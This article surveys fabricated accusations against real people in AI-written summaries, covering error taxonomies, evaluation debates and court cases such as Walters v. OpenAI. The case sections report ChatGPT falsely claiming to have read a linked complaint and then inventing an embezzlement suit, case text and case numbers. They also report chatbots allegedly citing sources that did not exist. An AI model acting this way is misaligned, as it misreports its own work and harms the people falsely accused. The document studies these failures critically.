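# Fabricated accusations against real people in AI summaries of documents

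## What counts as a fabricated accusation in a summary

A fabricated accusation is an unsupported claim in an AI-written summary that an identifiable person committed a crime or other serious wrong, or was charged with or convicted of one. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, summarize news reports, court papers and meeting transcripts, and search engines use them to write a paragraph above the results. Some summaries attribute a crime in the source to the wrong person, some present a suspicion as guilt, and others accuse someone of a crime when the source mentions none.

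Whether a sentence counts as a fabricated accusation depends on what the summary should be based on, and researchers use several competing sets of terms to describe this.

### Summaries and their sources

In grounded summarization, a model summarizes text it has received or retrieved and is meant to say only what that text supports. This text is called the source, whether it is one document or several. For example, an invented source might read, "Police arrested Paul Marsh on suspicion of stealing from the Harbour Fund. The auditor Dana Cole reported the missing money."

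A claim is unsupported when the source neither states nor implies it. In *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, annotators applied this test to each sentence, and a single failing sentence made the whole summary inconsistent. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models on answers drawn from long documents, likewise fails a response for one ungrounded claim. It also disqualifies responses that dodge the user's request, a rule that *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps in the benchmark's second version. Without that rule, a model could pass by writing almost nothing. It could avoid accusing anyone in a summary of the Harbour Fund story by leaving out the arrest, but the summary would be useless.

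For accusations, it seems right to read "implies" narrowly, as what a careful reader would conclude from the text alone. The two sentences imply that Marsh is a suspect, so a summary may call Marsh one, but they don't imply that Marsh had access to the fund's accounts, even though many readers would guess so. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) classes such guesses as errors and calls them "circumstantial inference", meaning conclusions a model draws from circumstantial evidence in a conversation. In its example, one speaker calls another "Honey", plausibly because they are parent and daughter, but the word alone doesn't establish how they are related. Other sentences need outside knowledge to check. "Marsh could go to prison" follows from the source only with some knowledge of criminal law, and *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) puts such claims in a separate category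 so that annotators need not force them into "supported" or "unsupported".

### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, and factual if what it says is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). It matters because a summary can accurately repeat a false claim from its source, or add a true claim that the source doesn't contain.

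Suppose the newspaper got the name wrong and police had arrested a Peter Marsh. A summary that repeats "Paul Marsh" is faithful to the article but false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of the reverse, in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

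Summaries often add true information that is not in the document. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) cite an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", which BART, an older summarization model, correctly expanded to European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 of BART's summaries and found 441 true additions and 421 that were false or that the annotators could not confirm. Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus on whether a summary may add true background, but they favoured allowing it. Ji and colleagues say that summarization generally has a very low tolerance for additions.

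The permissive view is hard to defend for accusations, whatever its merits for job titles. Readers can't use the source to tell a criminal record that the model happened to get right from one it made up, because the source contains neither. In the sample that Cao and colleagues checked, accurate additions were about as common as inaccurate ones. Whether an accusation counts as fabricated therefore depends on whether the source contains it. The definition includes a true conviction that the source never mentions, although "fabricated" is a slightly unfair word for that case, and excludes a libel that the summary copies accurately from its source.

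Researchers do not consistently distinguish factuality from faithfulness. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) judge a summary against the source article, so what they call factuality is faithfulness. The "factuality score" in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* also measures agreement with the supplied text.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to cover both faithfulness and factuality with one formula. "Hallucination" is the field's usual word for things a model makes up. Their definition has a reference world *W*, which fixes what is true, and a policy *P*, which determines which authority takes precedence when two conflict. A function *T* assigns each claim *c* in the model's output one of three values: true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if *T*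 is false for at least one claim. The formula tests faithfulness when *W* is the source document and factuality when *W* is the real world.

An invented accusation is hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose a summary of the Harbour Fund story contains the sentence "Police charged Ian Reed with the theft." The source never mentions Reed, so the sentence is strictly "unknown" rather than false, and Liu and colleagues hold that claims nobody can evaluate should not automatically count as hallucinations. But in their worked example of summarization, they add a rule that the source is a complete and authoritative account of the events. Under that rule, a charge missing from the source did not happen, so the sentence about Reed is false. The sentence can also be rejected as unsupported, which does not require pretending that two sentences of news contain everything there is to know about a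 theft.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Researchers usually divide unfaithful statements into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. As Ji and colleagues define them, intrinsic errors contradict the source, while extrinsic errors add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. "Dana Cole kept quiet about the missing money" is an intrinsic error because Cole reports it in the source. The sentence about Ian Reed is an extrinsic error.

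Other authors use different criteria. Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic error is a misuse of terms or facts that are in the document, and an extrinsic error is material produced without using the document. Bang and colleagues instead define "extrinsic" in relation to the model's training data, and they count anything that the input contradicts or doesn't support as intrinsic.

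These definitions can label the same accusation differently. "Dana Cole stole the money" is intrinsic under the definition of Maynez and colleagues, since Cole, the stealing and the money all come from the source. It is arguably extrinsic under the survey's definition, because the source does not rule out that the auditor who reported the loss also caused it. Bang and colleagues would call it intrinsic, but they would then have to call the charge against Reed intrinsic too. A count of "extrinsic errors" in one paper therefore cannot be compared with a count in another until someone has checked the definitions. Cossio (2025) reviews several of these overlapping schemes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* and concludes that the field is still working out its categories.

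### Four false sentences about the Harbour Fund

For accusations, it is more useful to ask how the wrong person or the wrong degree of certainty got into the sentence. This happens in four main ways. Each sentence below illustrates one of them and is false as a summary of the Harbour Fund source.

"Police charged Ian Reed with the theft" is a fabricated accusation because neither Reed nor the charge appears in the source. An accusation can also be fabricated against someone the source does name, as in "Police also suspect Marsh of arson", and readers can't detect it by looking for an unfamiliar name.

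A role error gives one person in the source the deed or status of another. For example, a summary might say "Dana Cole stole the money" when Cole is the auditor who raised the alarm. Tang and colleagues call the general fault "Mis-Referencing", where a property or event occurs in the source but belongs to somebody or something else. Pagnoni and colleagues place it under "Entity Error", a class that includes swapping who did what to whom.

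"Marsh has an earlier conviction for fraud" is an identity conflation if the conviction is real but belongs to a different Paul Marsh. The model has treated two people with the same name as one person. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, deliberately induced this kind of error, though without accusations. They told models to write short biographies using only supplied search results, with citations, and chose names that several people share. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Both dates are supported by Wikipedia, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man from American football.

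Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, studied the same confusion in question answering, using sets of documents about different namesakes. They consider the "merged answer", which combines facts about several people without distinguishing them, the most problematic outcome. They are less critical of an answer that gives one person's fact without making clear which person it concerns, and suggest that it can be more useful than no answer if one namesake is much better known. That seems reasonable for birthplaces, but with criminal records it harms the obscure namesake, because readers can attribute the famous person's conviction to them.

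Attribution loss is the restating of an allegation as fact, as when a source says the police suspect Paul Marsh of theft and the summary says "Paul Marsh stole the money". If a court later convicts Marsh, the sentence will be true, but that source will still not support it. The term "attribution loss" comes from *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025), which tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM with questions about 300 documents on the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States. In one case, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Hedges such as "is seen as" did not fix the problem, because they left out who held the view. Liu and colleagues say that anyone who breaks a text into claims for checking must also keep "X is true" separate from "X is likely true".

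Existing schemes for classifying errors include most kinds of fabricated accusation under other names. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) presents the most recent scheme, which sorts the distortions that appeared when models rewrote 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories into six types.

| False summary sentence | Kind | Tang and colleagues | Pagnoni and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
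|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police charged Ian Reed with the theft. | Invention | Extrinsic Information | Out of Article Error | Invented Addition |
| Dana Cole stole the money. | Role error | Mis-Referencing | Entity Error | Role Reversal (nearest) |
| Marsh has an earlier conviction for fraud. | Identity conflation | no separate class | no separate class | no separate class |
| Paul Marsh stole the money. | Attribution loss | Stating Opinion As Fact | Circumstance Error (nearest) | Claim Laundering |

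Some of the matches are loose. Role Reversal covers summaries that swap perpetrators and victims, but Cole is only the person who reported the loss. The row for namesakes is probably empty because all three schemes compare a summary with a single document, and two people with the same name seldom appear in one document.

Some sentences fit more than one kind. "A court convicted Marsh of theft" drops the doubt in the source and invents a trial. The closest label in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) is an intrinsic predicate error, in which the model misrepresents the source's main verb or words closely tied to it.

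### Where the subject ends

A summary that accurately reports an allegation made in the document has not fabricated an accusation. If the document says that police arrested Paul Marsh on suspicion of theft, a summary that repeats this has added nothing, even though it may do Marsh great damage and he may be innocent.

Unfair omission is closer to fabrication. If the source had a third sentence, "Police released Marsh the next day and apologised", a summary that stopped at the arrest would badly mislead readers, even though the source would support every claim in it. Park and colleagues count such gaps as "Selective Omission", but a definition that requires an unsupported claim has to exclude them.

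The accused must be identifiable but need not be named. "The fund's auditor stole the money" identifies Cole to anyone who knows the fund. When the alleged wrong is not a crime, whether it is serious enough to count is a matter of judgment, and any definition will leave borderline cases.

False accusations that a chatbot makes from memory also fall outside the definition, because the chatbot has no source to be faithful to. This excludes some of the best-known incidents, including two listed by Cossio, in which ChatGPT falsely accused a professor and a mayor. Cossio files them under "ethical violations", which describes the harm but not how the error arose. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, includes a related test that is useful but doesn't involve a summary. A user looks for information about a real person, and the prompt assumes a lawsuit that never existed. The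 models almost always rejected the assumption, except in the low-resource language that the developers tried.

The definition covers search summaries, even though typing a name into a search box can feel much like asking a chatbot. The system retrieves pages, writes a paragraph and links the pages beside it, so readers have reason to think the paragraph is based on those pages. If the model adds an accusation from memory, that claim is unsupported, just as it would be in a summary of a single article.

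Retrieval complicates the definition because the search engine may supply the wrong document. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of AI tools for legal research, notes that computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents supplied, even when those documents are irrelevant or wrong. The paper applies a stricter standard, calling an answer "misgrounded" if it misreads a source it cites or cites one that does not apply. Suppose someone searches for the Paul Marsh of the Harbour Fund and the engine finds only the court record of the other Paul Marsh. The model may summarize that record accurately, but if the summary attributes the conviction to the Marsh in the query, it is still an identity conflation, even though the error began when the engine retrieved the wrong page.

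## Three views of how the problem should be measured

Suppose one summary of the Harbour Fund story says that police arrested Paul Marsh on a Tuesday, and another says that a court convicted Marsh of theft. The source supports neither statement, and the false conviction is also a fabricated accusation. People who build and study these systems disagree about how an evaluation should score the two summaries. Some favour equal counting, which treats the errors alike. Supporters of checkable sources ask whether the reader can open a page supporting each statement. Supporters of harm weighting would count the false conviction more heavily than the invented Tuesday. Several of them also accept part of another view.

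### Equal counting

Under equal counting, an evaluator measures the share of summaries that contain an unsupported claim, regardless of what the claim is about. General leaderboards for faithfulness follow this rule. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, publishes one such rate for each model, based on more than 7,700 articles. *The FACTS Leaderboard* goes further and averages its grounding score with the scores from three other tests into a single number. Gemini 3 Pro led its 2025 table with an average of 68.8.

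The main advantage of a total error count is that developers can use it to compare a new model with an old one or with a competitor's, because all the models summarize the same articles from the same instructions. The total also includes many more cases than a count of accusations would. If a model makes five false accusations in a thousand summaries, a second run on another thousand could plausibly produce two or nine by chance, so a count of accusations is too unstable for ranking models.

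Equal counting also spares evaluators from moral judgments. Annotators only have to decide whether the source supports a sentence, not whether a false report of fraud is worse than a false report of arson, or whether an invented affair harms a priest more than an actor. People who disagree on those questions can usually agree on whether a two-sentence news story mentions a trial.

If fabricated accusations are like other errors, they should also become rarer as models improve. Google DeepMind (2024), which created the FACTS grounding test with Google Research, believes that comprehensive benchmarking and continued research will keep improving AI systems. Vectara hopes its leaderboard will spur developers to build more reliable models. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely accused Lemley of business misconduct,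 while ChatGPT 4.0 did not. This fits the expectation, but it is weak evidence about summaries because it involves one accusation against one person, made without a source document.

A hallucination rate depends on whether the evaluator counts faulty responses or individual hallucinations. When Hagar and colleagues tested three tools on their TikTok documents, 40% of Gemini's responses and 40% of ChatGPT's contained at least one hallucination, but Gemini's faulty responses averaged four hallucinations each, while ChatGPT's averaged 1.5. Neither count measures how harmful the unsupported claims are.

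### Checkable sources

People reading a summary need to know whether that summary is right, not how accurate summaries are on average. They can check it if they can open the page behind it. Supporters of checkable sources therefore measure whether such a page backs up each statement. The usual measures are citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement.

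Google makes this case for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the company designed them to show only information that high-quality web results support, so they generally don't "hallucinate" the way other products built on language models might. Readers can also check the summaries by following the links. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and tells users to click through to the supporting pages. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced that Google was putting more links next to the relevant text and adding previews of the linked sites, because people may hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads.

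A link to the source lets readers check a specific accusation, which a benchmark can't do. Suppose an overview falsely says that Paul Marsh of the Harbour Fund has a fraud conviction. A reader can open the cited court record, see that it concerns a much older Paul Marsh in another city, and reject the claim. The reader doesn't have to trust a detector or a company's average. Marsh can also point to the record when he asks for a correction.

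Hagar and colleagues reach a similar preference from journalism, where every claim needs a source. Two of 15 responses (13%) from NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers, contained hallucinations, compared with 40% for each of the other tools. For sensitive reporting, they advise newsrooms to choose tools that enforce attribution. If a tool has no citations, they suggest having the model mark the passage that supports each claim. The comparison is weak evidence that citations themselves reduce hallucinations, because the tools also use different models and handle documents differently, and a single author annotated only 40 responses.

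Google leaves much of the checking to readers, while the newsroom researchers Hagar and colleagues want tools that reject any output they can't trace to a specific source. The difference also matters legally, because a regional court in Munich held Google liable for overviews that falsely tied two publishers to scams, even though users could have checked the links (LG München I, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal.

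### Harm weighting

Supporters of harm weighting argue that a score misleads whoever relies on it if it counts an invented day of the week the same as a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime. In *ERRORQUAKE*, a study of how severe models' errors are, Wang (2026) objects that the usual error count treats a wrong publication date and an invented judicial opinion equally. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read medical prescriptions, puts invented medicines in a tier of their own because they can directly harm a patient.

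A made-up case shows how much can depend on this. Two models each summarize 1,000 news stories and never make more than one error in a summary. Model A gets 50 dates wrong. Model B gets 20 dates wrong and falsely reports five convictions. Under equal counting, A has an error rate of 5% and B has a rate of 2.5%, so B looks twice as good. Now give each wrong date a harm weight of 1 and each false conviction a harm weight of *w*. The totals are

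A = 50 and B = 20 + 5*w*,

and B is worse whenever *w* is greater than 6. Anyone who thinks a false conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong date should choose A, and the leaderboard would have told them to choose B.

A drawback of harm weighting is that someone has to choose *w*. The leaderboard's advice is right at a weight of 5 and wrong at 7, and no experiment on the models can determine which weight is correct. Supporters of harm weighting can reply that equal counting also involves a choice of weight, since it sets *w* to 1, which is harder to defend than 7 or 70.

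A wrong date in a summary mostly hurts the reader who relies on it, while a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime hurts that person, who did not ask for the summary and may never see it.

Several legal scholars make a similar distinction. Henderson and colleagues separate ChatGPT's mistakes about sums and dates from its "false claims that hurt people", and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that long-standing defamation law can be used to analyse damaging falsehoods from language models. Defamation law covers statements that injure a reputation but not most other errors, so courts have long made this distinction without a formula. Both works are about liability, though, and a rule for deciding who pays damages doesn't provide a number that a benchmark could use.

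Some severity scores grade the invention itself rather than the harm it could do. Wang reserves the top of the scale for confident invention. Hagar and colleagues grade hallucinations as mild, moderate or alarming, largely by how distorted or fabricated the content is. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models that interpret images, distinguishes weak or hedged claims from specific and elaborate inventions. The false sentence "Paul Marsh stole the money", the earlier example of attribution loss, might get a fairly low grade on scales like these because it is short, plain and close to its source. A harm weight has to be judged separately, by what the sentence could do to Marsh.

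### Where the views are compatible

An evaluator can report the unweighted rate, citation recall and a weighted score together, because all three can be calculated from the same annotations. For each sentence in a summary, an annotator can record whether the source supports it, whether a linked page supports it, and how much harm it could do if it is unsupported.

Work on severity often keeps the plain error rate for this reason. Wang recommends reporting severity alongside it. *RxScribe Bench* keeps its old blended rate next to the counts for each tier, labeled as superseded by them. The framework for image models reports how often a model hallucinates separately from how strongly, because a model with frequent but slight errors may differ in kind from one with rarer but more explicit false claims.

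Supporters of checkable sources also give some weight to harm. Google sets a higher bar for evidence on "Your Money or Your Life" searches, where the quality of information is critical, and tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive topics. But that rule depends on the search, and an ordinary search for someone's name can still produce a damaging sentence. Hagar and colleagues classed half of the hallucinations they found as moderate and 14% as alarming.

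Reporting several numbers doesn't settle which one developers should try to improve, and the numbers can move in opposite directions. Oumi, an AI company, tested AI Overviews in late 2025 and again in early 2026, scoring whether each overview was correct and whether the cited pages supported each sentence. Accuracy rose between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi's accuracy score measures factuality rather than faithfulness, so the result doesn't directly contradict a leaderboard like Vectara's. But a company could truthfully advertise more accurate summaries while the pages it links to fully support them less often.

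### The disputed questions

The views part on six questions, most of which evidence could at least narrow.

1. Do fabricated accusations have causes of their own? Equal counting works best if they come from the same faults as wrong dates, because a general improvement would then reduce both. Google takes a broadly similar approach to repairs, looking for solutions that help a wide range of similar searches as well as the one that went wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues, on the other side, that researchers use "hallucination" for such different failures that the word obscures their causes. If accusations arise mainly from namesakes or from lost attributions, for example, developers may need to work on those faults directly.

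2. Does a model's general error rate predict how often it falsely accuses people? If models that rarely get dates wrong also rarely invent convictions, a buyer can rely on the leaderboard and save the cost of a separate count. The case for harm weighting is much stronger if real models resemble Model B.

3. Do automatic detectors notice accusations? Evaluators can't read millions of summaries by hand, so all three views depend on software at scale, and a blind spot in the software would carry over into every score. There is some reason to worry. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two language models and found that they mostly measure expressed uncertainty. They gave higher scores to uncertain answers, which the paper does not count as hallucinations, than to the errors it does count. A method with that weakness could miss a false accusation in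 a confident sentence.

4. Do citations protect the person accused? They can do so only if the linked page bears on the claim and concerns the right person, and if enough readers open it. Links could even do harm, by making a false sentence look well sourced to people who never click. Supporters of checkable sources need evidence about readers here, as well as about models.

5. Does weighting errors by harm change the results? If the ranking of models stays the same under any reasonable choice of *w*, the argument about moral judgment has little practical importance. If the ranking changes, supporters of harm weighting have to justify their weights and show that different annotators would apply them in the same way.

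6. Should accusations be a class of their own? An evaluator could skip the weights and print the number of fabricated accusations on a separate line, much as *RxScribe Bench* does with invented medicines. That avoids choosing *w*, but someone still has to decide which wrongs are serious enough to include, and the counts will often be small. Supporters of equal counting could accept the extra line as a breakdown of the total. They would have more trouble with a rule that fails a model for false accusations however low its overall error rate is.

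## Recorded cases and how each accusation arose

Court filings and press reports describe a few false accusations in enough detail to show how they arose. Each error in the Harbour Fund example has a real counterpart, although the one for attribution loss is only a loose match. Courts have tested very little of the evidence, and several cases still rest on the plaintiff's allegations.

### Invention

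*Walters v. OpenAI* is the best documented case because both sides filed detailed accounts of the same conversation. On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigation of it. Frederick Riehl, a journalist and SAF board member, wanted a summary of the complaint, the document that sets out a plaintiff's case. He pasted sections of it into ChatGPT and asked for the factual allegations. ChatGPT summarized them correctly, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024).

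Riehl then started a new conversation, gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint, and asked for the accusations against the defendant. His version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access, and ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents online. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document and produced a summary about an unnamed SAF treasurer and chief financial officer accused of embezzlement. Riehl sent the link once more and asked whether ChatGPT could read it. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's.

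None of this was true. SAF had not sued Walters, he had never been its treasurer or chief financial officer, and the real complaint had nothing to do with him or with embezzlement. Riehl had not asked about Walters. The AI invented the crime first and named Walters as the culprit one prompt later.

When Riehl asked for details, ChatGPT made up more. It gave him a case number that belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), it also gave him the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist. Riehl searched for news of the accusation, found none, and called Alan Gottlieb, the head of SAF, who told him it was made up.

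The two conversations come close to a natural experiment on grounding, because the user, day, complaint and task barely differed. The main difference was that Riehl's first prompts contained text from the complaint, which ChatGPT summarized faithfully. His later prompts contained only the complaint's web address, and ChatGPT made up an embezzlement case.

The comparison is flawed because Riehl asked for "accusations" in the second conversation, which may have made an accusation more likely, and he got the false summary only after pressing a chatbot that had already declined. Chance also played a part, since neither Riehl nor Walters got the accusation again when they each re-entered Riehl's prompts word for word the next day. So a missing document doesn't always lead to an invented crime, and one correct summary isn't enough to show that pasting in the text always prevents one.

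ChatGPT never received the complaint, so this arguably wasn't grounded summarization. But Riehl asked for a summary of that particular complaint, and ChatGPT presented its reply as one, so anyone judging the reply would compare it with the complaint.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On May 19, 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts settle it. The law firm summary Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* sets out three grounds for the decision:

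1. The output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating actual facts. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI's disclaimers warned of errors, and Riehl already knew what the lawsuit was about.

2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he left OpenAI's expert unanswered. The court also classed him as a public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.

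3. He had no damages to recover. Walters conceded that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before a plaintiff can collect punitive damages.

The first ground matters most for other cases and is also the most doubtful. Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. The law professor Eric Goldman points out on his blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, all such lawsuits are moot. But he thinks Walters's case was too weak to show much about when developers might be liable.

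Riehl was also an unusually well-informed reader, since he had the real complaint and could call the head of SAF. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its filing that he suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters in files the public couldn't see. Nataly Tedone, a media lawyer writing for Inforrm, expects the real test to come from cases in which more people see a false claim and rely on it.

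*Murray v. Alphabet* may be an example of invention in a search summary. A Utah man alleges that Google's AI Overview falsely accused him of sex crimes. According to the law professor Eugene Volokh, in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, the plaintiff says that the accusations appear only in the overview. The case had just moved to federal court when Volokh wrote about it in May 2026. A few months later, his list of such suits still included *Keene v. Google*, which alleges that Google's AI invented a murder conviction.

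 That list, Reason's *Large Libel Models*, collects his posts on the subject.

### Role errors

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered criminal trials for years, entered his own name into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Copilot falsely described him as guilty of crimes he had reported on, including child abuse. Prosecutors declined to pursue his complaint, on the grounds that no human had made the statements.

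An AI system made the same kind of error when it described an Australian newspaper illustrator as the suspect in a murder story. The illustrator's only connection with the case was the artwork.

In both cases, the person's name could appear on the same page as the crime for an innocent reason, as a byline or a picture credit. Bernklau's name had appeared with many crimes over the years, but the illustrator's case involved a single story, so this can happen to someone without a long career in court reporting. It could presumably also happen to a judge, a defence lawyer or a witness.

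The evidence for a role error is more circumstantial here than the evidence for invention in *Walters*. It comes from the match between the false accusations and the work each person had done. That match is unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly for Bernklau, but it doesn't show which article Copilot misread.

### Identity conflation

Jeffery Battle of Laurel, Maryland, sued Microsoft in July 2023, representing himself. He alleges that the Bing search engine and Copilot conflated him with a convicted terrorist who has a similar name. The output mentioned a guilty plea to seditious conspiracy, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, an article from the law firm Haynes Boone. According to Volokh, the output merged two unrelated documents about similarly named people.

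No judge has decided whether Battle is right. He had a Microsoft account when he sued. Its terms require American users to take almost any dispute over Microsoft's services, including Bing and Copilot, to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. In *Jeffery Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland therefore sent the dispute to arbitration and paused the lawsuit. When Haynes Boone wrote about the case, it was still unclear from the docket whether the arbitration had finished.

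The case of the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac probably belongs here as well. According to the radio station CKOM, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with a Google AI Overview in December 2025 and cancelled one of his concerts. The overview falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. Global News reported that MacIsaac said he later learned the claims came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin also reported, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland.

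If those accounts are right, this is identity conflation, even if the two men share only a surname. Google's response is consistent with those accounts but doesn't confirm them. A spokesperson spoke in general terms about features misinterpreting web content or missing some context, and said Google uses such examples to improve its systems.

Unlike Riehl, the people who read this summary believed it. The First Nation later apologized publicly and said it had cancelled the concert because of incorrect information. MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, but the suit ended with a notice of discontinuance on July 29, as 105.9 The Region (2026) reported. The notice gave no reasons. The Ontario court never ruled on the summary, though a court in Munich has held Google liable for other false overviews.

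### Overstated allegations

Sergii Grybniak's lawsuits against Google and X concern the difference between what a regulator alleged and what a court decided. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused Grybniak of selling crypto tokens without registering the offering and of misleading investors. A federal court ruled for the SEC on registration but declined to rule on fraud without a trial, because there were genuine disputes about the facts. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the final judgment ordered him to pay a $100,000 penalty.

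Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and X's chatbot Grok cited federal court rulings as holding him responsible for deception or fraud. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh examines a sample of Grok's alleged output, which attributes the finding of securities fraud to both the SEC and a federal court. He considers the SEC part "quite true" but the court part apparently incorrect. As far as he can tell, no court found that Grybniak had committed fraud, and Grybniak never admitted it.

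Grok kept the attribution to the SEC but added a false one to a court, which gave the accusation more authority than it had in the source. This isn't quite attribution loss, because the original attribution survived. A reader who sees the word "according" may think the summary's attributions are careful.

An accurate summary would also reflect badly on Grybniak, since it could report that the SEC accused him of fraud and that he paid a penalty. He calls the provisions he settled under non-fraud provisions because they require only negligence. But two of them are in Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, and the SEC had charged him under that section's antifraud provisions. The error is therefore the invented court finding, and the damage it did is hard to separate from the damage an accurate summary would have done.

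Grybniak says that the false statements continued after he told both companies about them. His suits were new in June 2026, and his account of the companies' conduct is still an allegation. Volokh notes that newspapers often face this sort of claim, that they overstated what a document alleges. Judges may find it easier to handle than a claim that a chatbot invented an entire lawsuit.

### A contrast: *Starbuck v. Google*

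Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products, many of which accused him of sexual or violent crimes. He alleges that all 22 are false, and Google does not claim that any of them is true. Unlike in the other cases, the chatbots were mostly answering questions about him without a document to summarize, so most of the statements fall outside the definition of a fabricated accusation.

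Starbuck also alleges that the chatbots fabricated sources for their claims. If he is right, a reader could have believed the answers were based on real sources. Anyone checking them would have had to look for articles that did not exist, much as Riehl looked up a case number and found somebody else's lawsuit.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had misused its tools to produce the statements and had failed to name anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck's complaint describes two people who approached him after reading false claims from Google's AI, but it doesn't identify them.

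On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* proceed (Adams, 2026). At this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

Google had relied on *Walters*, but Adams found the comparison unhelpful. The Georgia court had evidence of what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw, while Adams did not yet have evidence of which disclaimers Google showed to whom. Starbuck also alleges that he notified Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared, whereas Walters never told OpenAI about the error before suing. Delaware law, unlike the test in *Walters*, doesn't require a plaintiff to prove that a reader believed the statement.

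Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbots' own output. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to a deliberate bias against him and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Volokh doubts that such "admissions" are evidence of anything (*Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Adams declined to rule them out before the parties had exchanged evidence. Volokh's doubt seems well founded, since Starbuck's case depends on the same chatbots having generated many false statements about him.

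### Who notices and who sues

Volokh counts Grybniak's two suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts. Nine lawsuits in three years could mean that false accusations are rare, or that the people accused rarely find out and sue. The count can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many summaries about real people the same systems produced in that time.

Whether people find out that they have been falsely accused often depends on luck. Walters learned of the accusation because the one person who received it was his friend. MacIsaac learned of his because the First Nation told him why it was cancelling the concert. If an employer read a similar overview and rejected an applicant without giving the reason, the applicant would not know to complain. Evidence can also disappear. Google changes its overviews frequently, and nobody managed to reproduce the output about Walters.

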